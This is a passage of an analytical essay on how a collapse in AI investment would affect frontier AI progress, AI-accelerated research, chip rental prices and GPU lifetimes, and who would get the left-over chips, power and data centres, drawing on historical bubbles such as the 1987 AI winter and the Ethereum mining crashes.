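Both estimates assume that experiments, which need chips, set the pace of research. Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of their main model. When they add human researchers in an appendix, halving compute growth still cuts capability growth by about 45%, as long as staff numbers keep rising. The AI Futures Model includes AI systems that do research, but gives experiments almost all the weight.

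If AI could find better methods with few experiments, capability might keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips, which people in the field call a software-only singularity. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model rules this out. A collapse would do much less to slow a company that had reached that point.

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic. METR staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including unreleased models' test scores and measures of training compute, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. thezvi quotes these findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's own index of test scores,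 progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarizes METR's reasoning that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but could not explain why it had lasted.

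So AI can speed up research while compute grows at its usual rate. This doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing, because Anthropic was adding chips throughout. The AI systems doing its research also run on chips, and they propose experiments that need more. METR foresaw no major bottleneck over the next 12 months, in compute or anything else, but it was studying a company that was still getting funding.

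A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. It sets the 2024 rate of progress at 1 and today's rate at 2, with AI research contributing 0.8 of the increase. It also assumes that compute growth falls from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, as in the earlier example. If AI research only multiplies what compute makes possible, progress falls to 27% of today's rate. If the 0.8 doesn't depend on compute growth at all, only the other 1.2 shrinks, to 0.32. The total is then 1.12, which is 56% of today's rate and still slightly faster than progress in 2024. The lower figure is probably closer for now, because staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting them and not yet doing research by itself.

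METR's findings are hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most informative. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify but argued that the details would help other developers go faster. METR noted that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

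AI still does badly at some parts of research that call for judgement. For an update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI completes much shorter pieces of real research work there than METR's chart would suggest. Naam adds that the gap has been widening.

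A company with plenty of chips can have its AI test a thousand mediocre ideas and keep the few that work. With a tenth of the chips, it would have to judge which ideas were promising before testing them. Unless AI gets much better at making that judgement, its contribution to research would shrink in a collapse along with the compute available for experiments.

### If one giant keeps spending

Each of these estimates describes a single developer. The best developer sets the frontier, so the frontier slows only as much as the least damaged developer does. Google is an obvious candidate, since it is both a frontier developer and a hyperscaler. It might even gain from a collapse, because if its budget stayed level while the price of compute halved, it could buy twice as much compute as the year before.

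But the price can't keep halving, and once it stops, Google would have to raise its spending to keep up the old pace. It would struggle to do that without borrowing, which the hyperscalers already rely on. If its closest competitors had just failed, Google's managers would also have less reason to hurry, and its shareholders might want the money back. So a surviving giant would more likely keep its spending flat than keep raising it, and the outcome would be close to the example where compute grows 1.4-fold a year.

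The survivor might also be in another country. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the frontier stopped advancing. If a collapse in America left China's developers unharmed, they could take the lead after about a year. They would then have to advance the frontier without stronger American models to distil.

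### Whether the lost time comes back

A slowdown does less to delay dangerous capabilities if progress speeds up afterwards. People who discuss deliberately slowing AI often call this an overhang. Developers hold back while compute or ideas pile up, then use them all at once.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of what happens after a pause. In the first, there is an underlying curve of progress that depends on the date, and developers jump back to it as soon as they can. In the second, they continue from where they stopped at their old speed. Suppose a developer that normally advances one step a year pauses for two years. A year after restarting, it is three steps past where it stopped in the first model and one step past in the second.

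AI Impacts expects the truth to lie somewhere in between. To work out where, it asks how good the result would have been if somebody had done a training run as large as GPT-4's in 2018, five years before OpenAI released GPT-4. If the result would have been nearly as good, compute is what matters, and a developer that regains its compute will catch up quickly. If it would have been much worse, developers need the intervening years of learning and can't skip them.

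AI Impacts thinks full catch-up is unlikely because each advance in AI helps produce the next. Developers learn from each large training run how to do the next one. Better models also bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, and help with the research. A developer that stops doing large runs loses some of these benefits.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes part of the problem exact. Gan's model covers the period between two milestones: AI that fully automates software engineering, and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed this takes 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, the lab uses half of it to make its models more capable, and quadrupling that research compute doubles the speed of research. Now suppose the lab starts τ months late. Gan shows that

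x₀e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

where K is the lab's total compute at a given time, G is its growth rate, x₀ is the share that normally goes to capability research and u is the time since the lab started. On the left is the research compute of a late lab that uses a smaller share, and on the right is that of a punctual lab at the same stage. Since they are equal, the late lab goes through exactly the same development, τ months later. After a year's pause the lab has four times as much compute, so it needs only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half.

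Gan wants the lab to put what it saves into safety research. A lab that wanted to catch up could keep using half its compute for capability research. It would then begin with twice the research speed and, by Gan's equations, finish about 23 months after the original start date instead of 30, recovering nearly seven of the 12 lost months.

All of that recovery comes from chips that other people went on making and installing during the pause. In a collapse, investors stop paying for those chips too. Gan's equations also give the delay when compute grows less, or even shrinks, during the lost year:

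| Total compute during the lost year | Final delay after losing 12 months |
|---|---|
| Quadruples, as in Gan's pause | 5 months |
| Doubles | 8 months |
| Stays the same | 12 months |
| Halves | 16 months |

The table optimistically assumes that compute growth returns to its old rate as soon as the year is over. A government can lift a ban on large training runs overnight, but after a crash, investors who have lost a lot of money usually come back slowly, and chipmakers that have cancelled new factories need years to build them.

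A short collapse would be more like a pause, because chips already on order would keep arriving for a year or more. If investors returned within that time, developers could recover much of the lost progress. After a collapse of several years, most chips would be old, some would have failed, and some researchers would have moved to other work. Developers would still have any better methods found in the meantime, so the first large training run after the slump might bring an unusually big improvement, but they would have to rebuild the industry before they could repeat it.

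### The AI winter after 1987

AI has been through a collapse before. In the early 1980s, companies and governments invested heavily in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by following hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules. Many ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers built for the programming language that most AI researchers used. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun could do the same work for less. Many expert systems were also expensive to maintain because people had to keep rewriting the rules, and customers lost interest.

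Governments cut back as well. In 1983 DARPA, the American military's research agency, had started a programme to build intelligent machines, including a self-driving vehicle. In 1987 Jack Schwartz, the new head of its computing office, sharply cut AI funding, and the agency soon gave up on the vehicle. In 1992 Japan ended its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that could reason, without reaching its most ambitious goals. By then most Lisp machine makers had gone bankrupt or were close to it.

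Research continued, but much of it was on different methods. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had popularised backpropagation, which developers still use to train neural networks. Three years later Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs used it to read handwritten postcodes. Statistical methods for speech recognition and translation also advanced during the winter. These projects needed little money by today's standards, and large companies such as AT&T and IBM paid for some of them with revenue from their other businesses.

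This gives some support to Remmelt's fear that a crash would push researchers towards new designs. The methods behind today's AI owe much more to those smaller projects than to expert systems. But these methods took a long time to become powerful. Neural networks became the dominant approach in computer vision only after 2012, when a team in Toronto trained one on two graphics cards made for video games and won a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers had known about backpropagation for a quarter of a century by then, but had mostly lacked compute and large collections of data. Once they had both, progress was very fast.

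AI did catch up then, but researchers got the compute almost free, because buyers of personal computers and video games had paid for better chips throughout the AI winter. AI was too small a customer for its troubles to affect chipmakers. Today AI companies and their cloud providers buy most of Nvidia's output, and their orders fund much of the work on the next generation of chips. If they stopped buying, sales of phones and games would still fund some improvement, but far less than the boom does. After a long collapse, frontier developers therefore could not count on having the cheap, much faster chips that AI researchers had in 2012.

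## Estimating how cheap left-over chips and power would become, and for how long

A collapse would probably delay better chips, but it could make existing ones much cheaper to rent. How far rents could fall depends on the operating-cost floor, the rent below which an owner would save money by switching a chip off. This floor mainly covers electricity, cooling, space and repairs. It excludes the purchase price, because switching the chip off doesn't recover that money.

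### What an hour of chip time costs

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI estimates that the rest of a server multiplies the chip's power use by 1.53, and that switches and other equipment outside the server multiply it again by 1.14, which gives 1.22 kilowatts per chip. The two factors come from Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, but H100 servers should not be very different. In Epoch AI's model of a typical American data centre, cooling and electrical losses add 14% over a year, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. An H100 at full power therefore uses about 12 cents of electricity an hour.

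Hosting costs more than the electricity alone. *GPU Cloud Economics Explained* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) puts the monthly cost of hosting a server with eight H100s at $1,871, or 32 cents per chip-hour. CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership* reports that landlords charge $170–200 a month per kilowatt, which comes to 28–33 cents per chip-hour. It also allows 4% of the server's price each year for spare parts, or 14 cents per chip-hour. The floor is therefore about 46 cents for an owner who rents space and makes repairs, but nearer 12 cents for one who has already paid for the building and does not repair broken machines. Staffing adds only about one cent, assuming a technician costs $150,000 a year and looks after 2,000 chips.

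Buying a server costs far more than running it. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) priced an eight-chip H100 server, with its share of the network, at $283,000–318,000. At $300,000 and 10% interest, the purchase costs $1.13 per chip-hour if the chips last five years, and running costs bring the total to $1.59. The total would be $2.18 if the chips lasted three years and $1.34 if they lasted seven.

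Measured AI's *Neoclouds* puts the May 2026 rent for an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.65. The other rents below are Nebius's prices in early December, from *Nebius Aktie unter Druck*.

| One hour of an H100 | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Electricity alone | 0.12 |
| Operating-cost floor, with rented space and repairs | 0.46 |
| Lowest spot price | 0.79 |
| Average spot price over 30 days | 1.34 |
| Full cost, if the chips last five years | 1.59 |
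| One-year contract | 2.65 |
| List price for access on demand | 4.50 |

The contract rent for an H100 could fall by 40% before a new chip stopped paying for itself, and by more than 80% before an owner would save money by switching the chip off.

Rents would probably stop falling well above the floor. Nebius does not rent out its older chips for less than 79 cents, even when they are idle and 46 cents would cover the cost. It presumably doesn't want customers who pay $4.50 to start waiting for bargains. The hyperscalers could also refuse to rent for less, and cheaper compute would attract new users. A fall to about $1, a third of the H100's rent in August, therefore looks more likely than a fall to 46 cents. The lowest prices would come from creditors who needed cash quickly.

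At $1 an hour, a server rented out full-time earns about $38,000 a year above its operating costs. A buyer who expected to use it for four more years and wanted a 20% return would pay about $98,000 for it, a third of its price when new. The buyer could make a good profit at a rent that had ruined the first owner.

### How many years of progress that is worth

Hardware improvements make computing cheaper over time, so a fall in rents gives renters lower prices earlier than they would otherwise have had them. If performance per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year, a threefold fall in rent equals about 3.3 years of progress (1.4^3.3 ≈ 3). Epoch AI measured faster growth, at 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). At that rate, the same fall equals about 2.8 years of progress, or 2.2 to 3.6 years across the interval.

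Epoch AI corrects for the number of bits a chip uses for each number, so it doesn't count a switch to less precise arithmetic as progress. Huang's law, a popular rule about how fast Nvidia's chips improve, mixes different levels of precision. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that this nearly doubles the estimate of progress. Anyone who relied on Huang's law would therefore think that a threefold fall in price was equivalent to much less time of normal chip progress than it is.

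The conversion assumes that rents would otherwise have fallen as hardware improved, but in 2026 they rose. In October, every chip model in one dataset rented for 9–143% more than it would have if its value had declined steadily over six years, according to Asianet Newsable. Even the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, rented for more than it had in January. The first part of a fall in rents would only reverse the rise caused by this scarcity. In May 2025, an H100 rented for about $1.95 on a one-year contract. A fall from that rent to $1 is worth about two years.

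The advantage is also temporary. Suppose rents drop from $3 to $1 and stay there, while under continued investment the price of compute would have fallen by a factor of 1.4 every year. After 3.3 years, renters would be no better off than if the boom had continued, and from then on they would be worse off.

### How long the chips would last

The better evidence suggests that a GPU under heavy load can last more than three years. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that GPUs at Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, work hard for five to six years and then do lighter work for several more. Many people believe the limit is three years, a claim that Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced to an anonymous investor's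 post quoting an unnamed Google architect, probably from a paid interview.

The best failure records come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Of 19,319 GPUs, 1,127 first failed by losing their connection to the rest of the machine and 3,093 through serious memory errors, according to *SSH-Net* (2026). So 22% had a major failure in nearly seven years, though some of those could keep working after a reset. Heat made a large difference. In the cages where cold air entered, Goedecke found that more than 95% of GPUs survived three years. After six years, the survival rate was above 90% in the best positions there and just over 60% in the worst. Today's chips use much more power than Titan's, so they may wear out sooner.

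Other parts of a cluster break too, not just the chips. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed the vendor to repair them. If every failure hit a different machine and nobody repaired any, a cluster would lose between a fifth and almost half of its machines in a year. A bankrupt owner may have no repair contract and no engineers left. Even routine faults need somebody to notice them. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) found that on Delta, another American supercomputer, the longest-lasting 5% of GPU errors accounted for 91% of the chip time lost while errors persisted. Left-over chips would therefore last much longer if the buyer kept the staff.

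A chip can also lose its value while it still works. In *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, Tully (2026) reports an investment manager's warning that the hyperscalers' hardware may be worthless in as little as three years. Patel and Nishball dismissed CoreWeave's talk of eight-year lives as "utter nonsense". Second-hand prices suggest a figure between three and eight years. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) tracked eBay listings for two Nvidia chips up to March 2026. The A100 sold for $1,900, down 84% from its launch price almost six years earlier. The older V100 sold for $60, down 99.4% in almost eight years.

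If chip prices had fallen only as fast as hardware improves, at 1.4-fold a year, the A100 would have kept 14% of its launch price and the V100 7%. The A100 kept 16%, but the V100 kept only 0.6%. The operating-cost floor explains most of the V100's shortfall. A chip is worth the rent it can earn minus the cost of running it, so its value falls to almost nothing as the rent approaches that cost, however well the chip works. These prices also slightly weaken the case that a collapse would speed up dangerous technology, because anyone who can use old hardware can already buy it for very little. *DumpsterCluster*, for example, describes running a large open-weight model on $60 chips. A collapse would make newer generations cheap too.

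Data centres replace older chips because newer ones do more work with the same electricity. Nvidia's B100 reportedly draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. During the boom, a data centre that has used up its grid connection has good reason to replace A100s with B100s. After a collapse, it would have spare power and little money for new chips, so it would keep the old ones longer. In a very deep collapse, even the newer chips would be partly idle. Owners would then switch off the oldest chips first, because the newer ones could do the remaining work for less than half the electricity cost.

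Old chips may also be worse for running AI agents than their speed suggests. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total compute grew 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on memory and the connections between chips, which are what the newest systems have improved most.

### A collapse creates no chips

A collapse would change the price of compute and who uses it, but it would not add any chips. The chips that came onto the market would already have been bought or ordered, and chipmakers would make fewer from then on. Total compute could at most equal what continued investment would have built, and it would soon be far lower.

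Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, a unit that counts a faster chip as several H100s. According to Epoch AI, the stock tripled in 2025, and quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The tripling means that about 10 million H100-equivalents were added in 2025. As a rough projection, continued growth at the same rate would add about 25 million more in 2026, bringing the stock to about 40 million by the end of the year.

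The projection then uses invented but cautious assumptions:

- 10% of the stock fails or retires each year in both cases.
- If investment continues, additions grow by only half each year, well below the recent pace.
- In a collapse, additions fall to 15 million in 2027 as companies take delivery of existing orders, then to 5 million in 2028 and 3 million a year after that.
- Frontier companies use 40% of the stock in 2026. Their share rises by five percentage points a year if investment continues. In a collapse they give up half of the compute they had in 2026.

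| End of year | Total, investment continues | Total, collapse | Outside frontier companies, investment continues | Outside frontier companies, collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| 2027 | 74 | 51 | 40 | 43 |
| 2028 | 122 | 51 | 61 | 43 |
| 2029 | 195 | 49 | 88 | 41 |
| 2030 | 302 | 47 | 121 | 39 |

In 2027, everyone outside the frontier companies would have slightly more compute than if the boom had continued. By 2028, they would have about a third less. Even if every frontier company closed and gave up all its chips, the others would have 51 million H100-equivalents in 2028, still less than the 61 million they would have had if the boom had continued. Different assumptions would move the dates, but recent additions to the stock of chips have been so large that the left-overs could outweigh the missing production for only a year or two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*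 notes that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips never wore out.

Compute could still be cheap in 2028, because many customers would have gone bankrupt or cut their budgets, leaving the rest with less competition for chips.

The low prices would end when demand recovered. If customers needed only half of the available compute after the collapse, and their use then grew by 20–30% a year, they would fill the idle half in roughly three to four years, or a little sooner as chips failed. This is close to the three years or more that Remmelt expected. Prices might rise sharply once the spare compute was used up, because chipmakers that had closed production lines could not reopen them at once.

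### Power, grid connections and buildings

The equipment around the chips lasts longer than the chips. Jean Zay's operators write off its electrical equipment over 25 years and its cooling over 20. The charity Nesta's *What is left if the AI bubble bursts?* puts chips at about 60% of the cost of a data centre, so about 40% of the money buys things that could outlive several generations of GPUs. Nesta thinks extra power could be the boom's most useful legacy, provided it comes from renewable sources and reaches the rest of the grid.

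During the boom, a site with a working grid connection is valuable because nobody can get a new connection quickly. According to CRA's *The economics behind data center growth* (2025), the wait for a gas turbine alone was several years. Hashrate Index, which follows the Bitcoin-mining industry, estimates that installing an H100 costs $42,000 at a former mining site and $50,000 at a new one. It considers the time saved worth more than the money saved.

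A collapse would remove much of this premium. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) counts the income GPUs lose while waiting for electricity as part of the electricity's cost. In one of its cases, raising the assumed value of an idle chip from $1 to $4 an hour increases that cost from $0.62 to $1.85 per kilowatt-hour. If chips earned little after a collapse, waiting would cost less, and a site with power ready would have less of an advantage.

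Cheap equipment would not make power free either. In the same paper, raising or lowering the price of a gas plant by 20% changes the cost of its electricity by less than 6%. Someone who got the plant for free would therefore save less than 30% of the cost of electricity and would still pay for fuel and upkeep. The price of gas matters more. Electricity for a site with 24,000 GPUs costs between 15 and 27 cents per kilowatt-hour across the paper's range of gas prices.

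Some of the left-over equipment would also be in the wrong place. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that much of the local equipment built for data centres would probably be unnecessary if they closed. Power plants could find other customers where there was demand, and long-distance transmission lines would be useful in most circumstances. But utilities would still have to recover what they had spent. Some states charge data centres an exit fee if they leave early. Elsewhere, Peskoe expects some utilities to ask regulators to let them recover the money from all their customers, so ordinary customers could pay more for electricity after a collapse, despite the spare capacity.

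The likely users of the spare power are other data centres, factories, and households that switch to electric heating and cars. Cheap power seems unlikely to help any dangerous field much. Electricity makes up about 7% of the full cost of an H100-hour, so even free electricity would hardly change how much computing a group could afford. In a deep glut, the share rises to about a quarter because rents no longer cover the purchase of the chips, but compute is already cheap by then. A virology laboratory or a drone workshop spends most of its money on other things. Enriching uranium for nuclear weapons once took enormous amounts of electricity, which is partly why the American government built its wartime plant in Tennessee, near large dams, but modern centrifuges use only a few per cent as much.

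### Railways, fibre and factories

People who expect some good to come from a collapse often point to earlier bubbles. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who studies financial manias, told Transformer that Britain's railway mania of the 1840s was the largest technology bubble relative to the size of the economy. Investors lost heavily, but hardly any of the lines fell out of use because fares and freight still covered the running costs, another example of the operating-cost floor. A century later the railways still had their routes between cities, even where they had replaced the rails.

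The fibre-optic cable of the 1990s stood idle for longer. An opinion piece on CoinGeek states that only 2.7% of the fibre laid during the boom was carrying a signal in 2002 and that 85–95% of installed fibre was still unused in 2004. It gives no source, so these figures are only a rough guide. They also understate the spare capacity, because engineers can greatly increase the capacity of a fibre already in use by changing the equipment at its ends. CoinGeek adds that demand took nearly a decade to catch up. The fibre stayed usable that long because buried glass barely ages, and the ducts around it, which accounted for much of the expense, last for decades.

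GPUs put in storage in 2027 would be hardly worth using by 2035 if hardware kept improving 1.4-fold a year, because new chips would do about 15 times as much per dollar. Progress would be slower after a collapse, but the old chips would still lose most of their value. Unused GPU time also can't be recovered later. So the benefit from left-over chips has to come within a few years, while much of the economy may still be in recession.

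Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School doubts that the data centres would find other uses. Their GPUs are good at mathematics but poor at ordinary jobs such as storage and backup, and many of the sites are in places with cheap land and power, far from their users. A former telephone-directory plant in Chicago now houses a data centre, but Greenstein finds it much harder to think of a new use for a data centre in the middle of Louisiana.

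Distance is the weaker of these objections. A reader of the Transformer article pointed out that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT takes about half a second to start answering. Greenstein is right that the chips would be little use to a bank or an online shop, but this does not reduce the danger. People who want cheap compute for dangerous work would mostly want it to train or run AI models, which these sites were built to do.

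The economist Carlota Perez objects to comparing AI data centres with infrastructure at all. In her view, infrastructure such as canals, railways and electricity grids opens new markets to everyone it connects, and a bubble can be useful because it pays for a complete network before any part of it makes a profit. She argues that AI data centres open no new markets because they sell what they produce over the internet, which already exists, and she compares them to very expensive steel plants or hydroelectric plants. Nesta bases its hope that a crash will leave something useful behind on her theory of technological cycles, but her objection gives that hope little support for data centres.

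Her distinction is about what an asset does for the economy, and it doesn't settle how long the asset lasts. A hydroelectric plant, for example, can run for a century. But the distinction helps explain why a collapse might matter for dangerous technology even if it did little for growth. A railway line is of little use without the rest of the network, but a factory can serve one customer. Likewise, a group training a model for a dangerous purpose would need only some of a data centre's machines for a few weeks, and the owner of a half-empty data centre would have good reason to rent them out.

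## Working out who would get the left-over chips

Cheaper compute helps rich and poor users in different ways. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which lets the richest developers go further than anyone has before.

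In their model, an investment of i dollars provides an amount of compute b = f_h(i), where f_h depends on how much compute a dollar buys. That compute produces performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on how good the algorithms are. Performance is therefore p = f_a(f_h(i)), so the same investment produces better performance when either hardware or algorithms improve. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

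A new capability, harmless or dangerous, reaches the largest investors first, then companies with moderate budgets, then academics and individuals. By the time individuals can afford it, the leaders have usually moved on to something better. The exception is when performance nears a ceiling and more compute adds little. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders can hardly improve and everyone else catches up.

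The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, but a collapse would shrink many of them. As the earlier example of a $6 billion training run showed, a developer can buy less compute only if its budget falls by a larger percentage than the price of compute. If rents fell by two-thirds, a university that lost half its budget could still buy 1.5 times as much compute as before. Leaders that lost more than two-thirds of their budgets would slow down while others gained on them, rather as they would under a performance ceiling.

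A smaller lead could make dangerous capabilities harder to defend against. Pilz and colleagues hope that leading developers will use their stronger models for defence, for example to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, and a smaller lead leaves less time for this. However, slower progress at the frontier also produces fewer new dangers.

The access effect would also come all at once and then weaken. Suppose that in a continuing boom, the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.4 each year and better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a given model by a factor of 3, so the cost of training it falls by a factor of 4.2. Suppose that in a collapse, rents for compute immediately fall by a factor of 3 and then stay level, while better algorithms cut the compute needed by only a factor of 2 each year. The table shows how long a small group would wait before it could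 afford to train the model.

| The model now costs | Wait if the boom continues | Wait after a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times the group's budget | 9 months | None |
| 10 times | 19 months | 21 months |
| 100 times | 39 months | 61 months |

The rates are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a collapse brings a sudden fall in price followed by slower progress. Groups that could almost afford a model would get it sooner, and groups far from affording it would wait longer. The table also applies only if the group keeps its budget through the collapse.

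### Buying sites and renting hours

The surviving giants would probably buy most of the complete sites. A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* expects companies like Google to "have their pick of the wreckage", including researchers and almost finished data centres. The commenter estimates that one company could continue the current approach until 2030 with 2–4 gigawatts of compute for training and the same amount for inference, and that revenue of $40–80 billion should cover this. Creditors would also find it easier to sell a site to one buyer who could take over the power contract and the staff than to sell the servers one by one. The giants also already own a lot of data centre capacity. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) reports that data centres companies had built for themselves made up 48% of working American capacity in June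 2026.

Others expect the chips to spread more widely. Nesta suggests that governments and non-profits could buy compute at fire-sale prices. It also recommends that governments plan in advance how to acquire decommissioned clusters. Small firms, universities, individuals and some criminals would mostly rent compute. Pilz and colleagues expect small groups to try a wider range of uses than companies do, because the groups' interests are more varied.

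Ownership of chips could become more concentrated while their use spreads, since the owner of a chip is often not its user. If Amazon bought a bankrupt neocloud, it would own more of the world's chips but could still rent them out by the hour. The type of owner would still matter, because a large cloud company can afford to check its customers, whereas an administrator trying to repay a bankrupt company's creditors may accept almost anyone.

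What small users could do with the chips depends partly on how fast the connections between the chips are. Training a large model requires chips to exchange results constantly, so a frontier developer needs thousands of them on one fast network. Running a finished model takes far fewer. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* lists the hardware needed to run several open-weight models, mostly from a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox.

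| Use | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Tens or hundreds of thousands on a fast network |
| Running Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model | At least eight GB300s; 64 or more chips in Mozilla's set-up |
| Running Inkling-Small, a smaller open-weight model | One B300 |
| Running many separate simulations, or many copies of a small model | Any number, in any location |

A user with only a few chips has to use a weaker model. The top score on one broad index of capability was about 63. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored about 53, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored about 40.

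The line between the two kinds of use can shift. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. Scattered chips can therefore train a model together, though this one was tiny by frontier standards.

A collapse would change little for short jobs. Eight B300s cost $76 an hour at Nebius's list price of $9.50 each, so a person can already afford to run a large open-weight model for an evening. Running those chips all year costs about $670,000, and a threefold fall in price would cut that to about $220,000. Cheaper compute would therefore matter most to groups that want to run models continuously or train their own. Criminals who break into other people's cloud accounts would benefit least, because they don't pay for compute.

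### What happened to the crypto miners' GPUs

Until September 2022, people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by "mining", which meant doing huge numbers of calculations, called hashes, that helped secure the network. Graphics cards were good at this, and miners bought millions of them. When mining stopped paying, miners sold the cards second-hand.

The first crash came in 2018, when the price of Ethereum fell from about $1,400 in January to under $100 in December. Nobody counted the cards that miners switched off, but the network's speed fell from nearly 300 trillion hashes a second in August 2018 to about 150 trillion the following spring. A typical card did about 30 million a second, which suggests that roughly five million cards stopped mining. The RX 580, a popular card that had sold for more than $400 at the height of the boom, cost about $100 second-hand in 2019. Most of the buyers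 wanted the cards for video games.

CoreWeave was an unusual buyer. Three former commodity traders started it in 2017 as an Ethereum miner called Atlantic Crypto. After the crash they bought equipment from struggling miners, and in 2019 they renamed the company and began renting out GPUs. CoreWeave has said its mining fleet grew to more than 50,000 GPUs, over 1% of the Ethereum network.

The crash also helped to spread AI, because it helped to create a new cloud company, CoreWeave, that chose to support outsiders. CoreWeave gave compute to EleutherAI, a group of mostly volunteer researchers, who trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 A100s and released it in February 2022. It was then among the largest language models that anyone could download. The A100s were data-centre chips, not old mining cards, so the model was not trained on cheap second-hand hardware.

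In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, and its demand for graphics cards disappeared in a day. The network had been running at about 900 trillion hashes a second. At 30–100 million hashes a second per card, that would take 9–30 million cards, though the real number was somewhat lower because specialised machines did part of the work. Miners moved some cards to other cryptocurrencies, but the largest alternative, Ethereum Classic, absorbed only about a tenth of the lost activity. The second-hand price of the RTX 3080, which Nvidia had launched at $699 and resellers had sold for more than $1,500 during the shortage, fell to about $500. Gamers again bought many of the used cards.

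OpenAI released ChatGPT eleven weeks later, and AI companies soon ran short of GPUs. But they still had little use for the miners' cards, which typically had 8–12 gigabytes of memory and sat in machines with very slow connections between cards. The chips left over from an AI collapse would be much more useful, since companies bought them to train and run large models. The mining crashes therefore probably understate how much AI work left-over chips could support. The crashes are a better guide to what happens to sites. Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner, went bankrupt in December 2022 and agreed in 2024 to lease much of its power capacity to CoreWeave.

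### China's idle data centres

China had a glut of AI chips in early 2025. Companies and local governments had started more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*. Up to 80% of the newly built computing resources were unused, according to Chinese media reports cited by Caiwei Chen in MIT Technology Review and summarized in AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). That is an upper figure and covers only new sites, so it doesn't mean that 80% of all Chinese compute was idle.

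The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s fell from a peak of 180,000 yuan to 75,000, or from about $4.30 per chip-hour to $1.80, according to TechSpot's summary of Chen's reporting. Owners also tried to sell GPUs, but a data-centre project manager told Chen that there were many sellers and few buyers.

Low prices did not fill the data centres because many were unsuitable for the work customers wanted. The owners had built them mainly for training, often in remote provinces with cheap power. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek published strong models that anyone could use, and many smaller companies stopped training their own. They now needed inference, which works best at sites close to users. Many machines stayed idle even when customers could use vouchers for free computing. The government aimed to have at least 60% of the country's data centres online by the end of 2025, according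 to Sixth Tone. Reuters reported in July 2025 that officials were also planning a national service to sell the spare compute.

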